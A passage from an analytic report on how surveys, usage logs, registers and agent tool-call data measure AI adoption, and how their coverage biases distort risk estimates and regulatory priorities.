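The respondents also differed from typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and only 12% were women. Reweighting could correct these proportions but would make the estimates less precise. To represent a population that is half women, each woman's answer would have to count about seven times as much as each man's, and the 9,700 answers would be only as precise as about 4,100 from a balanced sample. The survey would still describe only Claude users, and it can't show what else their employers use AI for.

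Chatterji and colleagues linked firms instead of people. They used a curated list and a language model to match ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to public companies, then linked those companies to their financial records. They found 534 American companies with usage data, but 117 dropped out because 50 had no usable financial year and 67 had started using the product after the last year with available records. Linking therefore removed some of the newest customers, whose uses may differ from those of earlier ones.

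Linking to official statistics would cover firms of every kind, because the Census Bureau holds records on all nonfarm employers. One Census project that Dinlersoz and colleagues describe searched 60 million applications for employer identification numbers and found about 22,000 with signs of AI between 2004 and 2023. About 1,300 of these had become businesses with employees by 2019, according to the Bureau's records. But it is often unclear from an application whether the applicant plans to use AI or sell it.

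The Bureau's researchers also wanted to link online résumés to official employment records but lacked the resources. They mention getting data directly from AI producers as an idea they could revisit.

Matching an AI vendor's customers to their survey answers would be especially useful because it would measure the survey's coverage. If 1,000 of the vendor's paying customers answered the Census survey and 600 reported using AI, the survey would have detected 60% of them. Researchers could repeat the calculation for different industries and kinds of use.

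### Bounds

Without a link, researchers can still calculate the range of values that the data allow. If a share r of firms replies and a share o of those use AI, the true share lies between

r × o and r × o + (1 − r)

The lower end assumes that none of the nonrespondents use AI, and the upper end assumes that all of them do. With a 10% response rate and 18% of respondents using AI, the true share is between 1.8% and 91.8%. The earlier range of 16% to 72% for purchased systems in the federal AI inventory is the same kind of bound.

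The width of the range is 1 − r, where r is the response rate, so surveying more firms does not narrow it unless a larger share reply. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) reports an average response rate of 16% for the AI questions in earlier waves. At that rate, 18% adoption among respondents would give a range of 2.9% to 86.9%.

Manski's *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse* considers ranges like these and the middle ground between them and conventional estimates, which rely on weights and imputed answers. The Census Bureau's weights adjust for nonresponse, but any such adjustment requires an assumption about the firms that did not reply. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls the most common assumption, that nonresponse is completely random, implausible for voluntary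 surveys.

Researchers can also express the uncertainty as a margin of error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes a total margin that combines sampling error with the worst possible error from nonresponse. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that the estimate with the smallest total margin is the middle of the range. For the Census survey, that estimate would be 46.8%, with a total margin of about 45 points, compared with a sampling error of about half a point. This result shows how much the usual 18% depends on assumptions about firms that did not reply, and it should not be read as evidence that 46.8% of firms use AI.

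#### Evidence about the firms that don't reply

The ends of the range require very odd response patterns. For 91.8% of firms to use AI, every firm without AI would have to have answered the survey, but only 2% of the firms with it. Each AI user in the sample would then represent 51 firms, and each non-user only itself. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) shows how to use a known response rate to narrow such ranges. With a 10% response rate, respondents must represent ten firms each on average, which rules out many sets of weights, but not the ones that produce the ends of the range.

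Modest assumptions narrow the range much more. If AI use among nonrespondents is between half and twice the rate among respondents, the true share is between 9.9% and 34.2%. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether that is reasonable:

- **The questionnaire's subject.** Most of the form is about prices, demand and inventories, so a firm's use of AI probably has little effect on whether it replies. Dinlersoz and colleagues do warn that firms that misunderstand questions about new technology may fail to answer in ways that are not random.
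- **Repeated requests.** Each firm receives four or five questionnaires a year. The Bureau could compare firms that always answer with firms that answer once. If the two groups use AI at similar rates, those that never answer are less likely to be very different.
- **Payments.** Banks' records cover firms whether or not they answer surveys. JPMorganChase found that 26.1% of its small-business customers with employees had paid for AI at least once, which makes a national rate near 1.8% hard to believe. Payments are much less useful for ruling out a high rate, because they don't include free tools.

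The Census Bureau found that AI use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, but this stable rate could still be biased if the same kinds of firms failed to reply throughout.

Respondents can also be wrong. Ramp quotes Census interviews in which businesses first answered no to the old question, about using AI to produce goods or services, and then turned out to use it for hiring, accounting, research or project management. The broader wording should have fixed part of this problem. Who fills in the form seems to matter less. Goldschlag cites a Census analysis suggesting that the respondent's position, from owner to administrative assistant, could explain only a modest difference in the overall rate.

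Bounds on what firms use AI for are even wider than bounds on adoption. About 117,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample answered the Census Bureau's AI supplement, again about 10%, and 52% of the AI users among them used it in sales and marketing. If all the nonrespondents used AI but none used it for sales and marketing, the true share would be 1%. If they all used it for that purpose, the share would be 99%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 52% estimate still depends on assumptions about which nonrespondents use AI and what they use it for.

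### Using the coverage formula in reverse

If researchers know a source's coverage, they can correct its shares directly. The coverage formula multiplies each use's true share by its coverage, so the correction divides by coverage:

s_k = (o_k / c_k) / Σ_j (o_j / c_j)

In the three-use example, customer chat was 45% of the log with coverage of 0.5, and coding was 55% with coverage of 0.8. Dividing each share by its coverage gives 0.91 and 0.68, or 57% and 43% of their sum. The true shares were 40% and 30%, so the correction gets their ratio right (4 to 3). But scoring people had a share of zero and coverage of zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so the log is consistent with scoring being even 90% of AI use.

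The public register in the same example covered scoring but not coding. Combining the two sources solves the problem. The table uses unrounded shares.

| Use | Share in log | Log coverage | Share ÷ coverage | Share in register | Register coverage | Share ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | 45.5% | 0.5 | 0.91 | 12.9% | 0.1 | 1.29 |
| Scoring people | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 87.1% | 0.9 | 0.97 |
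| Coding | 54.5% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

The ratio of chat to coding is 4 to 3 in the log, and the ratio of chat to scoring is 4 to 3 in the register. Since both sources include chat, the ratio of chat to coding to scoring must be 4 to 3 to 3. This gives 40%, 30% and 30%, which are the true shares.

The estimated shares are only as accurate as the coverage estimates. If the analyst mistakenly believed that the register covered 20% of customer chat instead of 10%, the same calculation would give 31% chat, 46% scoring and 23% coding, and scoring would appear to be the largest use in the economy.

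Real sources are also harder to combine because, as Babina argues, they record different things. Correcting a source for coverage can't turn a count of messages into a count of systems.

Estimates of coverage are rare, but auditors' findings imply that the Internal Revenue Service's first AI inventory covered at most 19% of the uses then under way. Researchers could do the same for private firms by visiting a random sample, listing all of their AI applications, and checking which ones appear in each source. Even a sample of a few hundred firms would show which kinds of use have coverage near zero.

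### Proposals for better data

Goldschlag's 2026 report for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, has eleven recommendations for American statistics. Most would measure AI's effects on jobs. Three bear directly on what firms and workers use AI for:

- Ask about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey, which covers at least 300,000 firms, and run the detailed supplement to the biweekly survey more often. Candidate questions include how firms use AI and how much.
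- Add questions for workers to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, including which tasks they use AI for.
- Have the large AI companies use one standard method to turn usage logs into task data, with help from statistical agencies.

Goldschlag also wants agencies to link firms' survey answers to employment records and to match AI companies' customer lists to official business records, as the Census Bureau already does with patents. Matching the customer lists would help because AI companies probably don't have the information to sort their customers by industry.

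An application-level survey would ask a firm to list its AI applications and report each one's technology, business function, purpose and supplier, along with the metric managers use to judge it. This is the only proposal here that would reliably capture the lender's credit model. It would also record which purposes go with which technologies, which Castellacci found no existing study does.

The objection to asking about each application is the work it would create for respondents. The U.S. Census Bureau estimated that its whole questionnaire, including the AI supplement, would take about 20 minutes, or about 39,000 hours across the 117,000 businesses that replied. At five minutes per application, a firm with 40 applications would need more than three hours. The survey could instead ask each firm to list its applications and then choose three at random, which would take 15 minutes plus the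 time to make the list. Each answer from the firm with 40 applications would then represent about 13 of them.

Listing their AI uses may be the hardest part for firms. Orrell reports the economist Susan Athey's warning that even the most advanced Silicon Valley companies have trouble quantifying their own processes. Federal agencies must by law list their AI uses, but they still leave many fields blank. A pilot in which interviewers help a few hundred large firms compile their lists would show whether the answers are good enough before anyone requires thousands more firms to fill out the form.

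Reporting by AI providers would put much less work on their customers. According to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), Keith Sonderling of the Labor Department named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data with it, and conceded that "the government does not have the data". How useful this is for measuring composition depends on whether the companies provide detailed figures by industry and task, or little more than they already publish. Pooling several providers' records would also show when one firm uses several vendors, but it would leave out predictive models that firms run on their own computers.

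Confidentiality is the main obstacle here. Chatterji and colleagues studied only a sample of OpenAI's public-company customers because rivals could learn a good deal from a full list. Statistical agencies already protect such records under strict rules, which is a strong argument for matching the records inside an agency and publishing only totals. But Goldschlag notes that some proposals would require changes to data-sharing regulations. Companies can also end voluntary arrangements whenever they choose.

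Cost affects every proposal. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that budget cuts are already undermining the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs several of the surveys Goldschlag wants to expand. Agencies also risk paying for questions about the wrong technology. Dinlersoz and colleagues note that the Bureau asked supermarkets about self-checkout lanes in 2017, but some chains later abandoned them and Amazon opened stores without checkout.

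Detailed surveys are also slow. At the workshop Orrell describes, the economist Diane Coyle argued for data that are timely and widespread as well as accurate. The 2023 Annual Business Survey collected data on firms' AI use from 2020 to 2022, but the results came out in the fall of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release.

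## What the biases mean for risk assessment and policy priorities

A regulator choosing which uses of AI to examine first needs an estimate of how much harm each one does. A common estimate multiplies three numbers for each kind of use k and adds up the results:

H = Σ_k N_k p_k h_k

Here N_k is the number of uses, p_k is the probability that one use causes harm, and h_k is the severity of the harm. Probability and severity come from incidents, tests and judgment. The number of uses comes from surveys, logs and registers, so the biases in those sources carry over into the estimate.

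The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. The Act gives no formula, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls the sum of probability times severity the most straightforward reading.

In the three-use example, 40% of AI use was customer chat, 30% was scoring people and 30% was coding. Suppose a chat or coding request has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1,000 of harm, so its expected harm is $1. A score has a one-in-100 chance of causing $500 of harm, so its expected harm is $5.

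| Use | Uses out of 100 | Harm per use | Total harm | True share of harm | Share estimated from the log | Share estimated from the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | 40 | $1 | $40 | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| Scoring people | 30 | $5 | $150 | 68% | 0% | 97% |
| Coding | 30 | $1 | $30 | 14% | 55% | 0% |
| Total | 100 | | $220 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring causes 68% of the expected harm, but an analyst who used the provider's log would estimate its share at zero. The log covers 44% of all uses, and those uses cause only 20% of the expected harm.

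The ranking depends more on the data source than on the severity figures. Scoring remains the most harmful use as long as one score does more than $1.33 of expected harm, so a regulator could underestimate its severity more than threefold and still rank it correctly. If the regulator used the log, the estimated harm from scoring would be zero at any severity figure, because the log records no scores.

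A source with low coverage can still give the right average harm per use if the uses it misses are no more harmful than the ones it records. The error in the average is

h_source − h_true = Cov(c, h) / c_avg

where c is a use's coverage, h is its expected harm, c_avg is the average coverage over all uses, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when the more harmful uses have lower coverage. For the log, this gives −0.528 / 0.44 = −1.20, which lowers the average from $2.20 to $1.00. The register has the opposite bias and gives an average of $4.48.

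A correct estimate of harm isn't enough to set priorities. Gasiola and colleagues argue that regulators should also weigh the benefits of a use, how far a rule would reduce the risk, and what the rule would cost. If inspections prevented 10% of the harm from scoring, they would save $15 per 100 uses. If mandatory code review prevented 80% of the harm from coding, it would save $24 per 100 uses, so coding should come first if the two measures cost the same. Regulators could not make this comparison from the log alone.

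### From one use to a year of use

The probability of harm depends on whether one counts single uses or a whole year. The invented lender scores 200,000 loan applications a year. If each score has a one-in-100,000 chance of seriously harming the applicant, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000 = 86%

Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower risk class. The lender could truthfully report either the one-in-100,000 figure or the 86%.

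An analyst who estimates probability only from past frequency would put the risk of an unrecorded harm at zero, which rewards companies for collecting little data. A more cautious analyst would use the upper end of the plausible range. If an auditor checks n cases and finds no harm, the upper limit of the probability, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. After checking 10,000 of the lender's scores and finding no harm, the auditor could rule out a probability above 0.03%, but a probability of 0.03% would still mean 60 harmed applicants a year. An analyst with only a chat log has checked no scores, so can't rule out any probability.

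The severity of a harm is hard to express in money. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but the Commission concluded in its assessment of the AI Act that nobody could put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead. They argue that severity is already the first consideration in the law. For example, the Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case.

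Under this approach, a regulator needs to know which serious uses exist before it needs to know how common they are. A register with a few hundred detailed entries could therefore be more useful than a log of a million conversations.

### Estimates of the high-risk share

Under the US government's rules, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is the principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. Brookings counts 445 such uses in the 2025 federal inventory, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, 351 uses (16.5%) had the earlier label, "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting".

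The number of labeled uses rose by 27%, so the lower percentage may not mean that government AI became less risky. More than a third of the fall in the percentage comes from NASA, which began reporting its research projects and labels only one of its uses high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 percentage would be 13.9%.

The definition also became narrower. The 2024 label covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome, even if it was not the principal basis. Of the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept a risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the removals by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

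FedScoop reports another 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Including them would raise the 2025 share to 15.4%. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. If the lender were a federal agency, it could argue that its loan officers make the decisions and merely consult the score.

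Some agencies removed the high-impact label from AI uses around the deadline for either applying minimum safeguards to those uses or stopping them. They may have wanted to avoid the work, or the deadline may have prompted an honest review. The label is also unevenly distributed across agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the total. The Department of Health and Human Services has the most AI uses of any agency but labels very few of them high-impact.

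#### Europe

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk under its proposed law. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 company systems under the drafts then in negotiation. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the true high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%. If the unclear systems split the same way as the others, the share would be 30%. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, the systems came mainly from industry, and the analysis predates an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

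Both estimates are now out of date. The Act took its final form in 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends it, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. Researchers therefore cannot compare any estimate with companies' own classifications under the rules for at least another year.

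The largest recent study is the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which used a language model and human reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The institute concludes that the Commission's range doesn't apply to German AI startups, but that range is an estimate of the share of applications that are high-risk, not the share of startups with at least one high-risk use.

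The startups have about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and spread randomly, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one, so the result is compatible with the Commission's range. The true high-risk share is probably above 7%, because a startup that makes one medical product is likely to make others, but the published figures don't show how far above. The reviewers also ignored the exemption for systems without significant risk, which makes their figure too high.

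High-risk uses appeared at 12.6% of the 111 startups that build generative AI and, by subtraction, at about 29% of the other 448. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in EU institutions, found a similar pattern when it mapped those institutions' systems (EDPS, 2025). Generative AI was dominant overall, but other types of machine learning were dominant among potentially high-risk systems. Sources that record mainly generative AI are therefore likely to miss a disproportionate share of high-risk systems.

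#### Actions taken by agents

AI agents can do harm directly, by sending an email or moving money, so researchers have also tried to measure how often they take consequential actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. A tool call is a single step in which the model runs code, opens a file or contacts another program. Based on context, Claude classified only 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% as involving a person in some way. The last figure is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

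The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of steps, not jobs. If every job took 125 steps and ended with an email to a customer, 0.8% of steps would be irreversible, but every job would include one. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents jobs with many steps, such as coding. People were involved in 87% of steps on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Some of the riskiest-looking steps, such as planting code to steal passwords or keys, are probably security tests, which Anthropic can't reliably separate from real use.

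*How are AI agents used?*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, studies what agents are equipped to do. It classified 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8% figure, since a developer can usually undo a change to a file.

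The same study counted 47 tool packages that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so the share that handle payments probably changed little. Download counts don't show whether anyone used a tool, and the data leave out companies' private tools. General-purpose tools such as browser controls now make up half of all downloads, and an agent can use the same tool to order stationery or file a tax return.

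### Uses that every source covers poorly

Of the sources on private firms, job postings and résumés are the most likely to reveal predictive systems that make decisions about people, such as a lender's credit model, but they don't show whom those systems score. The EU's database should eventually include such systems, but their risk class will still depend partly on the company's own assessment.

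Spending data miss an AI company's use of its own model because there is no invoice, and a firm survey counts the company as one firm among millions. Most of the evidence on this use comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times people intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Like the agent hours that Wilmers and colleagues counted at Anthropic, these figures show heavy use but not what the agents are allowed to change. An undetected mistake could affect thousands of firms if it ended up in a model that the company sells.

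**Military and security uses.** The federal inventory doesn't cover the Defense Department, and the Department of Justice withholds some information that is sensitive for law enforcement. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that law enforcement makes up 62% of the department's deployed uses in its 2025 inventory. The true share is probably higher, because the withheld uses are likely mainly for law enforcement.

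Random samples of conversations can miss rare uses with severe consequences. If 20 of a provider's 100 million conversations a year concern a dangerous pathogen, a random sample of one million has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If the sample did contain one, the provider's privacy rules would probably remove it from the published results, because those rules drop groups with few accounts. The provider could search its whole log for such conversations, but outsiders can't.

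Public registers partly offset the lack of data on the first of these, but only for government. Most other sources have the lowest coverage where a single use can do the most harm, so they are likely to understate the average harm per use.

### Present use and catastrophic risk

A critic could object that usage data are the wrong evidence for catastrophic risk. Whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, depends on what future systems can do rather than on what most firms do with AI today.

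The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an economy has a billion ordinary uses of AI a year, with an average expected harm of $2.20 each, or $2.2 billion in total. If ten other uses a year each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, their combined expected harm would be $10 billion. Those ten uses would account for 82% of all expected harm but only a hundred-millionth of all use, so ranking uses by how common they are would put them last.

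Expected harm is not a reliable guide either, because no usage record could supply the one-in-1,000 probability. If the analyst had guessed one in a million, the expected harm would be $10 million, and the ten uses would look unimportant. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same weakness in the formula, under which an extreme but unlikely harm can count as minimal risk. They recommend estimating risk under several interpretations of probability, which would at least show how much the result depends on the guess.

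But deployment data still help to estimate catastrophic risk, for three reasons. First, a model can act on a harmful tendency only if it has the tools to do so, as *How are AI agents used?* points out. A model with no access to payments can recommend a fraudulent transfer but can't make it. The risk therefore depends on how many agents have such access and what they can reach, even if the models stay the same.

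Another reason is that people may give existing models more freedom over time. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were handing over more work to models that could already do it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the product and its users were also changing, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. But if Anthropic's interpretation is right, tests of new models would miss part of the growth in risk.

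Usage data also show how many organizations depend on the same model. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have one, and the chance of more than 30 is negligible. If all the hospitals instead use one model and would all fail after the same faulty update, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. If each failure does the same damage, expected harm is the same in both cases, so a regulator would need data on suppliers to tell them apart.

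Usage shares shouldn't set priorities for catastrophic risk. Data on access, oversight and dependence are more useful, especially if they are available early. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar was published on a public site in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered its own and eight months before OpenAI did. Public tools can give some warning of what agents will soon do, but people who build dangerous tools have little reason to publish them.

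### How the choice of source changes policy

According to the St. Louis Fed, several early papers took the Census Bureau's low adoption rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, which raised questions about what the gap between firm and worker adoption meant for productivity. A government that accepted this reading might have subsidized adoption. When the Bureau broadened its question, the measured rate rose from 10% to 17%, which weakened the case for a subsidy even though firms' behavior had not changed.

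Evidence on jobs depends just as much on the source. A labor ministry that saw only Anthropic's August 2025 API data, in which 77% of records showed automation, might prepare for layoffs. If it saw only the Census supplement, in which 66% of firms that reported an effect on tasks reported only augmentation, it might fund training instead. Neither figure measures employment, so the ministry would do better to track staff numbers at firms that use AI heavily.

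Policymakers can easily concentrate on chatbots because chat logs are large, detailed and frequently updated. This could affect how a regulator is staffed. In the appliedAI Institute's results, about 59% of the generative AI startups have only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. A regulator who planned for these startups alone would hire people to check disclosures. But among all the classified startups, high-risk systems are about as common as those with only transparency duties, so the regulator would also need specialists in areas such as medical devices and recruitment.

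Ranking and pricing systems appear even less in usage data. The best evidence on them came from X's published code and the lawsuit against RealPage. Classifying AI by business purpose doesn't make risky systems easier to find, because Castellacci's efficiency category groups risk scoring with ordinary cost-cutting.

Different decisions therefore call for different sources:

| Decision | Source to start with | What to add |
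|---|---|---|
| Whether firms need help to adopt AI | Firm surveys with a broad question, by size and industry | Worker surveys, for use that managers don't know about |
| Whether AI is replacing workers | Firm surveys linked to employment records | API and agent logs, for early signs of which tasks firms hand over |
| Which systems to inspect for unfair decisions about people | Registers and surveys that list each application | Complaints and court records, for harm that people already suspect |
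| Which limits to put on agents | Agent logs, counted by job as well as by step | Tool downloads and incident reports |
| How exposed an industry is to the failure of one model | Payment records and providers' customer lists | Cloud companies' resale records |
| Which catastrophic risks to prepare for | Tests of what models can do | Trends in agents' access and oversight |

Regulators may have to collect their own data on AI systems used in decisions about people. If a financial regulator inspected 200 randomly chosen lenders and found credit models at 60 of them, it could estimate that 30% of lenders use such models, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Nonresponse would not be a serious problem if the regulator had the power to require answers. Inspectors could also ask what each model predicts, how the lender judges it and how many applicants it rejects, which even a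 very large log of chatbot conversations could not show.
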